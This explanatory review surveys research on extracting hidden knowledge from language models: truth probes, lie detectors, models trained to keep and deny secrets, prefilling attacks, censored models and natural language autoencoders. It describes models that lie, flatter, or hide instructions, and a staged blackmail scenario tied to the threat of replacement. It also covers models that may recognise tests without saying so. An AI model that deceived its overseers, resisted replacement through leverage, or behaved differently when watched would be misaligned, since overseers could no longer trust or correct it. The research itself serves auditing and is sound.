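Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. Testing the probe on prompts with Bob shows which it learned, because a probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

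They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the correct ones the probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs performed best, recovering 89 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

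A harder version of the test more closely resembles people supervising a model that knows more than they do. The probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In addition problems, for example, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75 percent of the gap.

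The results depended heavily on which layer was probed. Early layers contained little information about the answer. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts still gave the right answer for Bob's prompts, but in later layers they sometimes switched to Bob's answer, perhaps because the model was preparing its output. Someone using a probe on a real model could not check it on prompts like Bob's, so Mallen and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the layer that needs only trusted questions. The rule is to use the earliest layer where the probe's margin over chance is at least 95 percent of the best layer's margin.

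CCS did worse, recovering 66 percent of the gap in the first test and 54 percent in the harder one. When it was trained on all the questions at once, as its inventors intended, it recovered just 15 percent on Bob's hard questions. Varying the question wording also reduced its recovery on one model, Mistral 7B, from 67 percent to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 percent. However, CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, so its score on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to its score on Bob's hard ones.

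Probes can also flag suspicious answers without correcting them. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions to establish a normal pattern, then measured how far the outputs for each new question departed from it. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, even though they used no examples with Bob to build the detector. This is a simple form of the mechanistic anomaly detection that the Alignment Research Center hoped to develop.

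Detection was weaker, at 0.69 to 0.90, on three datasets where fine-tuning had changed the model's answers much less. This is some evidence that the detector was not simply responding to the unfamiliar name. But those scores are still well above chance, so the name may have helped.

The quirky models are favourable subjects in one respect, because they learned most of their knowledge in pretraining, before a small LoRA adapter added Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead rely everywhere on a mechanism that matches the truth only on questions people can check. Its answers to the easy questions would all be correct, so a probe trained on them would fit equally well whether it tracked the truth or that mechanism.

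### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can predict a label from information that the model does not use. To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, Mallen and colleagues edited the model's activations. They reflected each activation across the plane that divides the probe's "true" side from its "false" side, then ran the rest of the model's computation. If the model relied on the direction perpendicular to that plane, its answers should have changed.

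Reflecting activations along the difference-in-means direction changed the answers much more than reflecting them along the direction found by logistic regression, so the best direction for reading an answer was not the one that most influenced the output. The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes had generalised best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model tolerates edited activations poorly and errors build up over later layers, so the small effects do not prove that the model ignores the information.

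An accurate probe can help an engineer find a faulty program whether or not the model lied. To claim that the model lied, an auditor must also show that the model believed its own statement was false.

### Getting a model to label its own data

Later work on unsupervised elicitation (getting accurate answers from a model without any correct labels) has looked for consistency across whole sets of answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

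In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels every example as true or false. A program resolves contradictions by choosing the most probable consistent labels, then divides the examples into several parts. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the labels of the other parts and then relabels that part. After several rounds, the model trains on the final labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that ICM and related methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It argues that this is because a large model can fit a small set of correct labels in many ways, most of which generalise badly, and favouring answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model narrows the choice. This is a good reason to expect coherence to help, but it depends on true answers being more coherent under the pretrained model than the alternatives.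 Farquhar's objection applies again if another set of beliefs is equally coherent.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, PCA and a probe trained on comparing the sizes of numbers, an easy task with known answers. They did not run ICM, but they included a related method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels.

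The first challenge was to find truth when another feature was more prominent. When a prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements from a fact-checking website were correct, but almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

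This answers a possible defence of CCS, that nobody would meet "Banana" and "Shed" in real data. Political leaning and agreement with a named person are common in real text. An earlier repair, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), aimed to stop CCS from picking up such features by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried the technique in preliminary tests and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

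The second challenge was unbalanced data. An auditor looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to train on. When at least 99 percent of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The number-comparison probe was not trained on those commands, so the imbalance did not affect it. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

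The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident only about the maths, but every method was nearly as confident about the politics. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easy task, helped with some of these problems but solved none of them reliably.

Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures could go unnoticed. People would use unsupervised elicitation where they have no correct answers to check it against, so a method could label statements by political leaning for a long time before anyone found out.

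### Truth probes in newer models

Probes trained with some labels look more promising. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues found that these probes could generalise reasonably well with limited supervision, and recommended them for eliciting latent knowledge. It is still difficult to know which kinds of falsehood the labels have to cover.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one type of truth work on others in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types worked well on the other four, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together, including sycophancy, worked well on all of them. A general truth direction therefore seems to exist, but training a probe on narrower examples may not find it.

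The same study found that sycophancy and the other types of truth were more closely aligned in base models, which have not been through chatbot training. Chatbot training seems to have separated them. This makes it harder to train a probe on easy factual questions and then use it to detect flattery, since the chatbot training that encourages flattery may also prevent the probe from detecting it.

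Cooney tested four lie detectors. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. But when the lies came from fine-tuning, two established detectors, one of which was a probe, had typical accuracies of 52 and 50 percent, no better than guessing. A new probe that reads the model's activations while it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied did somewhat better, at 65 percent.

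Cooney distinguishes two possible uses for these tools. The results leave it plausible that a probe could be one source of evidence among many in an audit. The more ambitious use, supporting a claim such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has that goal", is far beyond current methods. Published figures also need checking. After Cooney corrected a calibration error in the code for one well-known probe, the share of lies the probe caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell from at least 96 percent to 73 percent.

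Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because it detects only false statements, and a model can mislead someone without making any. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models can do this reliably.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not produce

The quirky models and Cooney's lying models gave wrong answers because fine-tuning or a prompt had led them to. Gekhman and colleagues looked for ordinary facts that a model encodes but fails to state, even though it was not trained or told to hide them. They measure knowledge with K, which, for a given scoring method, is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. K resembles the AUROC but is computed over the candidate answers to a single question.

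One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B under three methods: the probability that the model writes the answer, the probability that it replies "True" when asked to check the answer, and the output of a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers.

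| Answer | Correct? | Writing it | Checking it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When the score is the probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers but lower than "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Checking raises K to 5/8. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" under checking, which does not count as a success. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

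In this framework, knowledge is hidden when an internal score, such as the probe's, beats every external score, meaning any score that relies only on the model's output probabilities. The average gap of 40 percent that Gekhman and colleagues found is between the probe and the best of three external scores, which was always the checking score. Llama's gap was only 14 percent because Llama was good at checking answers. Some knowledge that looks hidden when a model writes an answer can therefore be extracted by asking the model to check one.

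The probe's training was designed to make it compare answers to the same question. It learned mainly from questions the model could answer, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, both produced by the model. None of the test questions appeared in the probe's training data.

A better ranking is of limited use if the right answer is not among the candidates. The models answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly when they wrote their most probable answer word by word. Generating 1,000 answers and letting the probe choose raised this to 23.7 percent. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing, the probe chose correctly 32 percent of the time. Much of the knowledge the probe revealed could not improve the models' answers, because the models never generated the answers it would have chosen.

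A better external score might narrow the gap, since no experiment can try every possible one. The evidence also comes only from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each question appeared in a single wording. The definition also ignores related facts. A model could count as knowing the capital of France because it ranks "Paris" first, even if it doesn't know that Paris is in France.

### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced threshold

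In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe not trained on the logical structure being tested separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

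This knowledge is less hidden than it seems, because the model's output scores also reflect it. Before the model picks a word, it gives "YES" and "NO" a score each. The difference between those scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, without a probe. The model favoured "YES" for both kinds, but more strongly for valid ones. Moving the threshold between the two answers by a single number, chosen using other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe barely outperformed the score difference, at 0.989 against 0.980.

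Comparing the two scores can help diagnose a failure. If the output scores rank the answers well but the model still answers badly, the threshold is probably at fault. If only the probe ranks them well, the model has information that is not reaching its output. If neither does, a linear probe has nothing to recover. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves around a grid and asked the model to check the ant's final position. On long paths, neither ranked the answers well, with the probe scoring 0.58 and the output 0.54. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59, so the model seemed to have some information that did not reach its output.

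The threshold argument is strongest against studies that compare a probe with a model's final yes-or-no answers. It has less force against Gekhman and colleagues, who compared rankings with rankings, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score would leave K unchanged. Villuri and colleagues' second objection is that, in experiments where a model wrote its own answers, ten simple features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Unreliable correctness labels could also make a probe look more informative than it was. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by using a language model as a judge and checking its verdicts against human ones. It is still unknown whether their 40 percent gap would hold up in a comparison with features of the answer text.

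## Models trained to keep a secret

Gekhman and colleagues had to infer from a probe's scores that a model knew more than it wrote. If researchers instead train a model to keep a secret, they know what the secret is and can count how often a tool recovers it. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known trait so that they can test methods for finding it. Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds, each of which uses a piece of information but denies having it.

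### Three secrets

The Taboo model, named after the board game, gives hints about a secret word but never says it. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open chatbot, and each copy has one secret word, either "gold", "moon" or "flag". The training data contained 300 conversations in which the assistant gave hints and the user guessed wrongly, plus 150 examples of the assistant refusing to reveal the word. A hint for "gold" might mention wedding rings or alchemists. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

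The second model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives its secret in the prompt. Each prompt combines an ordinary question with an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. In one example, the question is when smartphones were first made, and the encoded instruction is to reply as a telegram. The model writes a telegram but does not reveal the instruction when asked. About 43,000 training examples taught it to obey such instructions, and 5,000 to keep them secret.

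The third is the User Gender model described earlier, which infers the user's gender and denies knowing it. It has a male and a female version. In the training data, the answer to a question about the user's daily iron needs was 18 milligrams for one version and 8 for the other.

A model that had learned nothing would also deny knowing a secret, so Cywiński and colleagues gave each model a task it could do well only by using the secret. They told the Taboo model to think of any word and hint at it, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. The second model had to follow encoded instructions that were not in its training data. The third answered 400 two-choice questions whose right answers depended on the user's gender. All three did far better than they had before fine-tuning, and about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt.

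The Taboo and User Gender datasets are small, and each concerns a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training of this kind can leave unnatural traces in a model's activations. They compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six Taboo models, with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated web pages. An AI agent that could see what the differences encoded worked out the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions.

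Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns gold, a model can reduce its errors by representing gold all the time, even in a text about plumbing. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the effect in their tests. Cywiński and colleagues therefore added ten times as much ordinary chat to the two small datasets. They had left the chat out in an earlier draft, and the white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the Taboo model.

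### Reading the secret from activations

To give good hints about gold, a model must represent gold somewhere in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues looked for such representations at one middle layer of each model.

The first tool was the logit lens. After its last layer, a model rescales the activation, multiplies it by a large matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step early. For an activation h from a middle layer, it calculates

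softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The result shows roughly what the model would write if its calculation ended at that layer.

The same group had tried this on 20 Taboo models in an earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). In a model whose word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The peaks often came at small, predictable words such as "a" and "the". The lens's output is also noisy. In one example from the "gold" model, the top-ranked words included "gold" in several spellings and languages, mixed with "sorry" and "apologies".

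The second tool uses cosine similarity to compare an activation with the model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it first enters the model. Cosine similarity is 1 when the activation and an embedding point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This comparison may be better at showing which ideas are active at the current word than the logit lens, which shows predictions of the next word.

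The third tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a small number of features from a dictionary of many thousands. Because it can use only a few at a time, many features come to correspond to recognisable ideas. Each feature has a short description based on the texts that activate it, such as "references to valuable materials, particularly gold".

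Some features are active almost everywhere and give little away, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them with a score adapted from search engines:

score(f) = (average activation of feature f at the chosen positions) × log(1/d)

Here d is the fraction of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature for gold has an average activation of 10 and is active on one token in a thousand. Its score is 10 × 6.9 = 69. A feature for punctuation with an average activation of 40 that is active on half of all tokens scores 40 × 0.69 = 28. The auditor received either the descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to them.

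### Starting the model's answer

The most successful black-box method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, as though the model had already agreed to reveal the secret, and lets the model continue. The model is unlikely to refuse partway through a sentence that begins as a disclosure. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that training taught the model to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but may not have affected what it writes as the user.

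Cywiński and colleagues also tried filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that gives secrets away, making the model choose its words more randomly, and adding noise to its activations.

### How often an auditor guessed right

Cywiński and colleagues scored the tools by using a second, smaller language model as an auditor. It read one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. They chose a weaker auditor because the most advanced models will probably be more capable than any model available to check them. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the Taboo word and one at the user's gender, where a random guess would be right 50 percent of the time. For the encoded instruction it had five guesses, and GPT-4 rated how close the best one came, so those figures are similarity scores, not success rates.

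Ordinary prompts were requests for a hint or for everyday advice, while direct prompts were demands for the secret. Each cell below gives the percentage for ordinary prompts, then for direct prompts. Cywiński and colleagues used prefilling and its variant only with direct prompts.

| What the auditor saw | Taboo word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
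| + logit lens | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
| + embedding similarity | 85 / 3 | 49 / 52 | 56 / 58 |
| + feature descriptions | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| + feature tokens | 85 / 3 | 35 / 42 | 58 / 61 |
| + prefilled answer | – / 4 | – / 96 | – / 95 |
| + prefilled user message | – / 7 | – / 97 | – / 98 |

White-box tools doubled the auditor's success on the Taboo word when the model was giving hints. Applying the same tools to the original Gemma model lowered the auditor's success to 30 percent or less, so the useful information came from the fine-tuned model. But no white-box tool was best for every secret, and with ordinary prompts two of them made the guesses about encoded instructions worse. Feature descriptions also had an advantage on gender, because the auditor first discarded every feature unrelated to gender but did not filter the logit lens results this way. An auditor who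 did not know what kind of secret to expect could not have done this filtering.

With direct prompts, prefilling almost solved two of the three cases. The remaining methods (noise, random wording and examples of indiscreet assistants) never added as much as 10 points.

### Why prefilling beat the tools that look inside

Cywiński and colleagues believe that their models often refused without activating the secret, leaving the white-box tools nothing to find. A model can say "I can't reveal the word" without activating "gold". This would explain why the logit lens worked much better on hints than on refusals. Prefilling avoids the problem because the model has to retrieve the secret to finish the sentence. In the group's earlier study, prefilling revealed the word in 15 percent of the Taboo models before a game began and in 70 percent after three turns of play, which fits the idea that a secret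 is easier to extract once the conversation has activated it.

Prefilling also produces an answer in plain words, while the white-box tools give the auditor up to 200 tokens or descriptions to interpret. Some of these are misleading. For example, in the male version of the User Gender model, embedding similarity often ranked words for women above words for men. The auditor is a small model, and a more capable one might do better with the same lists, so the comparison partly measures the auditor's ability to interpret them.

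The wording of the prefilled text mattered too. Ten openings for the User Gender model succeeded between 45 and 88 percent of the time on a separate set of test questions, and Cywiński and colleagues used the best one. They also chose the layers for the white-box tools by testing on two of the models. Someone auditing a model with an unknown secret could not tune either kind of method this way.

Prefilling failed on the Taboo model for a different reason. The model rarely refused, but it completed the sentence with the wrong word, often "secret". When the prompt also asked for the word in another language, the model revealed it far more often. Training had apparently suppressed the English word but not its translations, which Cywiński and colleagues regard as a quirk of how they built the model.

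The Taboo word is also easy to find without any of these tools. In Cywiński and colleagues' earlier study, a second language model that saw only the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95 percent of the models. The Taboo model is mainly useful as a simple test for new methods, and researchers have since used it to test natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences.

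### How far planted secrets resemble real ones

All three secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning on artificial data. A secret that emerged over a long and varied training process might be spread more widely through the model and be harder to find.

The way a trait is trained into a model strongly affects how easy it is to detect. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the habit much more easily in some models than in others, and a training method that made one habit easy to find could make another hard to find.

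These results cast doubt on the usual remedy of adding unrelated data. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount and tested the models with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, the extra data made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Cywiński and colleagues used ten times as much unrelated data as secret data. Their earlier draft suggests that this made their test harder, but it does not guarantee that their models are realistic. Szablewski and colleagues' oracles identified 41 percent of habits that were trained in directly, but only 16 percent of those that models had learned only by imitating another model's answers.

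Poor training can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published model organisms with a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. In a different set of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues say that Cywiński and colleagues did not report whether their models had kept their general knowledge or their quality as chatbots. Damage to the models could therefore explain some of the logit lens's weak results.

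An auditor has a further advantage if they have a copy of the model from before it learned the secret. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the output scores of a Taboo model before and after fine-tuning and recovered words such as "selfies" and "photographers" when the secret was "smile". Many real models have no such copy, and Szablewski and colleagues found that white-box tools generally did worse without one.

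### Censored models as a natural test

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain political subjects, so researchers can study how to extract hidden knowledge without first training a model to hide it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used such models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Qwen3 models, for example, often make false statements about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information.

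Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on 10 of these and tested them on the other 90. To get the correct answers, they had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, answer each question 20 times. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500. A judge model then scored each answer from a censored model for honesty, from 0 to 100, based on its accuracy and completeness.

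GPT-4.1 mini scored 94 on this scale, Qwen3-32B scored 43, and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 17. These low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The selection also favoured questions that the model answered falsely over questions it refused, so the test is more informative about overcoming falsehoods than about overcoming refusals.

Having the model write the user's message, which had worked best on the planted secrets, now lowered the scores to 38 and 16. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored answer, while the smaller one tended to stop early. Prefilling the model's own answer raised the scores to 53 and 23, and putting the question in a document for the model to continue, without the usual chat format, raised them to 63 and 35.

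The best method for Qwen3-32B was to put 16 unrelated questions and their correct answers before the real question, which raised its score to 66. Unrelated small talk also helped, so the examples probably did more than encourage honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may have less effect later in a conversation. The smaller model improved most after fine-tuning on honest answers. Over ten attempts at each question, it gave 73 percent of the facts, up from 26 percent. The training examples did not cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have known these facts.

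The two best black-box methods also worked on much larger models. Having the model continue a document raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15 to 83 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27 to 76. The 16 examples raised MiniMax-M2.5's score from 27 to 75. No method removed all the false answers.

White-box methods had mixed results. Steering the models towards truthfulness helped somewhat, but sparse autoencoders revealed little because most of their features reflected words already in the text. The logit lens also seems poorly suited to this kind of secret, since it is best at finding single words and stating a censored fact usually takes a sentence.

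The censored models could often recognise their own false answers when these were presented as another model's work. Casademunt and colleagues asked the two Qwen3 models whether answers presented this way were accurate, and the models were right 86 and 83 percent of the time, averaged over true and false answers. GPT-4.1 mini was right 92 and 96 percent of the time on the same answers, and probes trained on unrelated statements reached 71 and 83 percent. But when the smaller Qwen3 model was asked whether its own last response was inaccurate, it was right only 34 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model's judgement of a statement can therefore be more reliable when it does not treat the statement as its own.

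Censorship can also depend on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models answered politically sensitive questions factually in English but refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, but in Chinese it refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, so testing it only in English would not have revealed the censorship.

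## Natural language autoencoders: turning activations into sentences

Lists of tokens or feature descriptions are poorly suited to secrets that take a whole sentence to state, so other researchers have tried to make language models describe activations in ordinary prose.

### Asking a model about an activation

The simplest approach needs no training. *Patchscopes* (2024) takes an activation from one run of a model and places it in a second run, where the prompt encourages the model to describe the activation's content. SelfIE (2024) works similarly. The description may sound plausible but be wrong. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains.

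LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. In one training example, a user tells the target model to include a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. A second model receives the target's activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. It learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes, which the researchers know to be the correct answer because of the user's instruction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes-style methods, which give a model a kind of input it has never learned to read. The review adds that the skill may not generalise well.

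*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened the training to include answering yes-or-no classification questions and predicting the words around an activation. The resulting oracles worked on material unlike their training data and matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

An oracle's answer can depend on how the question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When the subject was a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. The researchers' minimal training recipe probably made both problems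 worse. But any question gives an oracle material for a plausible answer, and a researcher who has no idea what a model is hiding may not know what to ask.

### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. If a description captures what an activation contains, a model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study.

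The first model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, and includes a placeholder token whose embedding the program replaces with the activation. The verbaliser then generates four or five short snippets, without access to the text the target was processing. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only the snippets. It is a copy of the target cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a learned final step that converts its last activation into an estimate of the original.

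If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from always guessing h̄. If that error averages 0.50 and the reconstructor's error averages 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one with the same error as the constant guess scores 0.

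Training begins with a warm start, because a plain copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next word. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to write each list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

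The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's more successful attempts more likely. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for a description when the reconstruction from it is closer to the original. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the newest descriptions. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

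This reward doesn't require readable English, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Training therefore also penalises the verbaliser when its word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

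This method avoids one cause of the human simulator described earlier. No person rates the explanations during reinforcement learning, so the verbaliser is not rewarded for writing what a person would believe. However, it is rewarded for writing the truth only when the truth helps the reconstructor. Its habits of description come from the warm start, which is one language model's guess at what another would be thinking.

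### Explanations that led to a cause

The most convincing results are those where an explanation pointed to something the researchers could then check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In a transcript with a Russian reply, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language.

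The reconstructor also lets researchers test an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the other lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on this model.

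Putting "mouse" into the edit might have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation at one token of the formula to say that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", then steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect.

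Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief that the model based its choice on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading. Steering may have just given the model the information that even numbers now lose points, as an extra line in the prompt could. The state influences the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, since changing the size of the reward changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

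### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations to see whether it behaves dangerously. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. If the model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour may reveal little about what it would do in a real case. Models sometimes write down such suspicions, but they might also have them without mentioning them. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone and voiced no suspicion, but an autoencoder's explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

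Because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader model found a reference to testing in at least one explanation. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

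The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. The model was counted as aware of being tested in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had an awareness rate above 5 percent, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives awareness rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent for conversations on claude.ai.

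In the second manipulation, steering, the researchers added a vector associated with being tested, which raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector lowered awareness. In the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every case, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

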